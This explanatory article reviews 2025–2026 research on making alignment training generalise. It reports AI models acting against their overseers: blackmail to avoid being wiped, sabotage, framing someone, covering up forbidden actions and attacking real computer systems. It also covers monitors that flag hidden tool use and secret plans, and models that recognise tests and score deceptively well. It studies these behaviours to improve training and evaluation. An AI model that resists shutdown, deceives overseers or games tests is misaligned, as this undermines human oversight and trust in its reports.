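Waymo can describe a closed lane or a flooded road and collect examples of it. Language models also need to behave well in situations that nobody has thought to describe. Much of alignment training, which is training for good conduct, also relies on examples of known problems. Researchers find a case of misconduct, write better responses to similar cases and train the model on those.

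In 2025, Anthropic published a set of fictional dilemmas in which models from several companies sometimes acted harmfully. In one, an AI with access to a company's emails learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe it. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of alignment training using this test and two others, which tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22 per cent of the time.

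One proposed explanation for Claude's misbehavior as an agent is a gap in its earlier alignment training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That training did not include an agent reading emails and using software, so in such scenes the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. This explanation fits a result from the research dilemma, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

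### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious fix, training on dilemmas much like those in the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an AI that inspects ships' propellers could sabotage a rival system whose hasty inspections miss dangerous faults. They trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI rejected the unethical option, and misconduct on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell even less when they selected the transcripts with the scoring model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning at the time, probably because that model's scores were unreliable for such dilemmas.

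The researchers then generated new responses under extra instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI still resisted the temptation in every transcript, but it was now more likely to discuss its obligations instead of ignoring the temptation. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent. Enlarging the set from roughly 30 million to 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) reduced it to about 1 per cent.

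A refusal with no stated reason is consistent with many rules. An AI that leaves its rival alone may be following a rule against sabotage, or it may just be doing its assigned work. A stated reason rules out some of these possibilities. Learning to write out the ethical considerations before acting may also more directly make a model more likely to act on them. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

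In the most efficient training data, the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks the AI for advice. In one example, a power grid's security architect asks whether to let automatic defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks why an earlier automatic response blacked out 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations also cut misconduct to about 1 per cent, with 28 times less data than the larger set of test-like dilemmas.

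### Different situations or better responses

Kutasov and colleagues argue that the advice is more likely to help in other situations because it is so unlike the test. But their comparisons suggest that the quality of the responses affected the test scores more than the choice of situation did.

Claude wrote each piece of advice in two stages. It was first told to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act, and drafted a response. It then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, not much lower than with no advice at all. When they left out a similar step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2 per cent, within the margin of error of the full method's result.

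| Added training data | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, refusals only | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, refusals with reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice, responses not rewritten | 19% |
| Advice, full method | about 1% |

Better responses lowered the rate by about 12 points for the test-like dilemmas and 18 for the advice. Switching between the two kinds of situation changed it by only a few points, whether the responses were weak or strong.

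The advice conversations were also more similar to the test than they sound. Claude planned the scenarios after receiving a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The users in the conversations face much the same choice between a goal and a rule as the AI does in the test. The main differences are that a person faces the choice and the AI only discusses it.

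Another difficulty is that the researchers compared many datasets by their test scores, and they call this trial and error one of the most important parts of the work. Choosing data this way fits it to the test by hand, without gradient descent. In a made-up example, 20 datasets all lead to a true misconduct rate of 5 per cent, and researchers measure each over 200 runs. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically score about 2 per cent. Luck might therefore explain a difference between 3 and 1 per cent, but not a fall from 22 per cent. Choosing by test score can also favour data that happens to suit these three dilemmas, and more runs would not correct for that.

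A broader check makes this less of a worry. On an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many kinds of misconduct, the advice-trained model did better than models trained on either the small or the large set of test-like dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues report that training close to the test did not reduce misconduct on held-out audit measures, which is what the patching view predicts. A model that no longer blackmails could still find another way to avoid being wiped, which would be a nearest unblocked strategy.

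Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on the test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very unlike those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The audit does not show whether the advice worked better because it covered different situations or because Claude had rewritten it with the constitution in view. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the responses to the test-like dilemmas. They could test this by rewriting those responses in the same way and repeating the audit. If the gap disappeared, developers could safely train on the situations they fear most, as long as the responses were good enough.

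### Tools that the model never needs

In many of Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments for harmlessness, a user asks for something harmful and the model is rewarded for responding well. Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of software tools and longer, more varied background instructions to some of these environments. The tools were not useful for the task, and the user's message stayed the same. Models trained on the mix of changed and unchanged environments improved faster on the blackmail test and the other dilemmas.

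One possible reason is that tools had been a misleading cue. If nearly all the examples of refusing harmful requests are plain chats, and tools appear mainly in training for programming and other work, a model can learn to be careful only when it has no tools. Adding tools to the harmlessness examples breaks that link, much as adding pictures of camels on grass would break the link between camels and sand.

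The size of the effect is uncertain. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction substantial in its introduction and the improvement small but significant in its results section. The researchers also changed the tools and the background instructions together, so the tools may not have caused the improvement.

### Stories and documents about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on data even less like the test. They combined text that imitates ordinary web pages, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, with stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not focus on blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. A mixture of over 300 million tokens cut the blackmail rate from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent. A large mixture with more emphasis on stories cut it from 65 per cent to 19 per cent.

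This is a smaller proportional fall than the advice produced, and it took about a hundred times as much text, though the starting rates differ too much for an exact comparison. The gains lasted through later reinforcement learning and also appeared on a light version of the audit. It is still unclear how fully the models had taken on the character in the documents, because they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

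OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. Researchers took three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose well, another on 230,000 in which they choose badly, and the third on neither set. All three then had the same further training in mathematics, programming and reasoning.

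On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a textbook and mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. In conversations that tested concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the copy trained on documents about good ones. Both did better than the copy trained on neither set, so the documents' topic may have mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well.

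The amount of training data probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's result was worse, since each set of documents had about 340 million tokens. OpenAI's pattern did not hold on a version of the blackmail test, where the copy trained on good conduct did better than the copy trained on bad conduct. Part of Anthropic's success may therefore be specific to blackmail.

The later training also differed. According to Anthropic's summary, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), another of its studies, found that a model generalises better from alignment training if it has first learned the content of its specification, the document that describes how it should behave. OpenAI deliberately left alignment training out of its experiment, so its results could not have shown this kind of benefit. This explains at most part of the difference in results, because Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail even when little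 alignment training followed.

### Holding out a whole kind of misconduct

Training that fixes one known kind of misconduct can also reduce it on new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents tuned their methods on several public tests. The best methods also reduced misconduct on a test the agents had not used and in longer, multi-turn audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents designed each method for a single failure, so the results are mainly evidence that a fix carries over to new cases of the same kind of failure.

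A stricter test is to train on several kinds of misconduct and hold out another. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this with monitors, models that read another model's conversations and flag misconduct. They started with a basic training set that excluded seven kinds of misconduct. For each kind, they trained a monitor on the basic set plus examples of the other six.

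Such a monitor might do well only because one of the six kinds resembles the seventh. To check this, the researchers also trained six separate monitors, each with one of the extra kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. If the monitor trained with all six kinds catches more than these do together, it has learned something from the combination that none of them learned with only one kind. The table shows the share of misconduct caught by monitors built on the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2.

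| Held-out kind of misconduct | Basic training | Any of six narrow monitors | One monitor trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret plans to harm the user | 37% | 58% | 82% |
| Hidden use of tools | 3% | 24% | 41% |
| False claims about tools | 1% | 28% | 31% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Manipulating the user | 83% | 91% | 89% |
| Answering disguised harmful requests | 46% | 69% | 61% |
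| Writing insecure code | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some kinds of misconduct, but not reliably. It helped with secret plans in all six models tested. With hidden tool use, the three Gemma monitors improved by 15 to 17 points, while the three built on Qwen2.5 improved by about a point or got worse.

The comparison is somewhat biased against variety. The researchers set each monitor to flag 1 per cent of ordinary safe conversations, so the six monitors together could flag up to 6 per cent, while the single monitor could flag only 1 per cent. The single monitor caught more of every kind than one with basic training alone, and the average rose from 31 to 52 per cent. This second comparison is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to add the six kinds, even if some of the gain comes from resemblance.

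Insecure code is the clearest failure. The other six kinds of misconduct mostly show in how the model treats the user or uses its tools. But a program with a security hole can look like a normal, helpful answer, and training a monitor on flattery or secret plans does not teach it to find the hole. These results also may not carry over to the model's own conduct, because a monitor only has to recognise misconduct, and a model might recognise blackmail and still commit it.

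Anthropic's researchers do not regard the problem as solved. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so at least some of these incidents probably involved models trained with those methods. The incidents don't show that the methods failed to reduce misconduct, because nobody knows how often the same models would have misbehaved without that training.

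### Unusual dilemmas and the recognition of tests

In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd proposes training models directly on the decisions that matter most, using scenarios in which a model could evade human control, gets a chance to run the world or has to think about its own goals. Developers would also vary details that should make no difference, such as the setting and conversation length. Herd compares training a chatbot and hoping it could run the world to training a network on ordinary forks, then showing it a two-tined wooden one from below a glass table. He thinks a small share of such scenarios would add little to the cost of training and make good conduct more robust, though he doesn't expect it to solve alignment by itself.

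According to Herd, a model may have learned to represent both honesty in general and honesty only when someone can tell. Developers reward honest answers only when they can tell that they are honest, so both rules fit the training data, just as running to the right and collecting the coin both worked in CoinRun's training levels. Adding more scenarios does not separate the two rules if developers can check the answer in every one.

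The main objection to the proposal is that training on strange, high-stakes scenarios may teach a model to recognise tests. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic had already tried something very similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of being tested. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into the inner workings of models, recalls that Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's tests of misconduct but realised when it was being tested. Herd called this really bad news for alignment in general. He suspected that the model learned to treat the added examples as a separate category because they were too few and too similar in form.

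A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a score. If a model recognises a share r of test scenes and always behaves well in those, then

measured misconduct = (1 − r) × misconduct in scenes it takes to be real

A model that misbehaves in 20 per cent of the scenes it takes to be real will misbehave in only 1 per cent of tests if it recognises 95 per cent of them and behaves well in those. It can get this result even if its behaviour outside tests has not improved.

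The timing fits the objection, since Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on the test-like dilemmas. But that training cannot be the only cause. Another commenter noted that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already very good at recognising tests.

Advice to users looks like an ordinary chat, so training on it is less likely to teach a model to recognise a staged dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues also used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have remembered it. The models could still have noticed that a scene was artificial, and *Teaching Claude Why* does not report how often they did. Some of the fall from 22 to 1 per cent may therefore have happened because the models got better at recognising tests. The audit may have the same weakness, because a model can also recognise an audit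 as a test.

Recognising a test may sometimes make a model behave worse. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test as well as the task, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Their beliefs about a test's purpose may have led them to ignore warnings they would otherwise have obeyed. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

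Developers can check test scores against real use in this way only for common situations, such as a warning during a routine task. The decisions Herd wants to train on, such as whether to escape human control, are too rare, and a developer would not want to wait for enough of them to measure.
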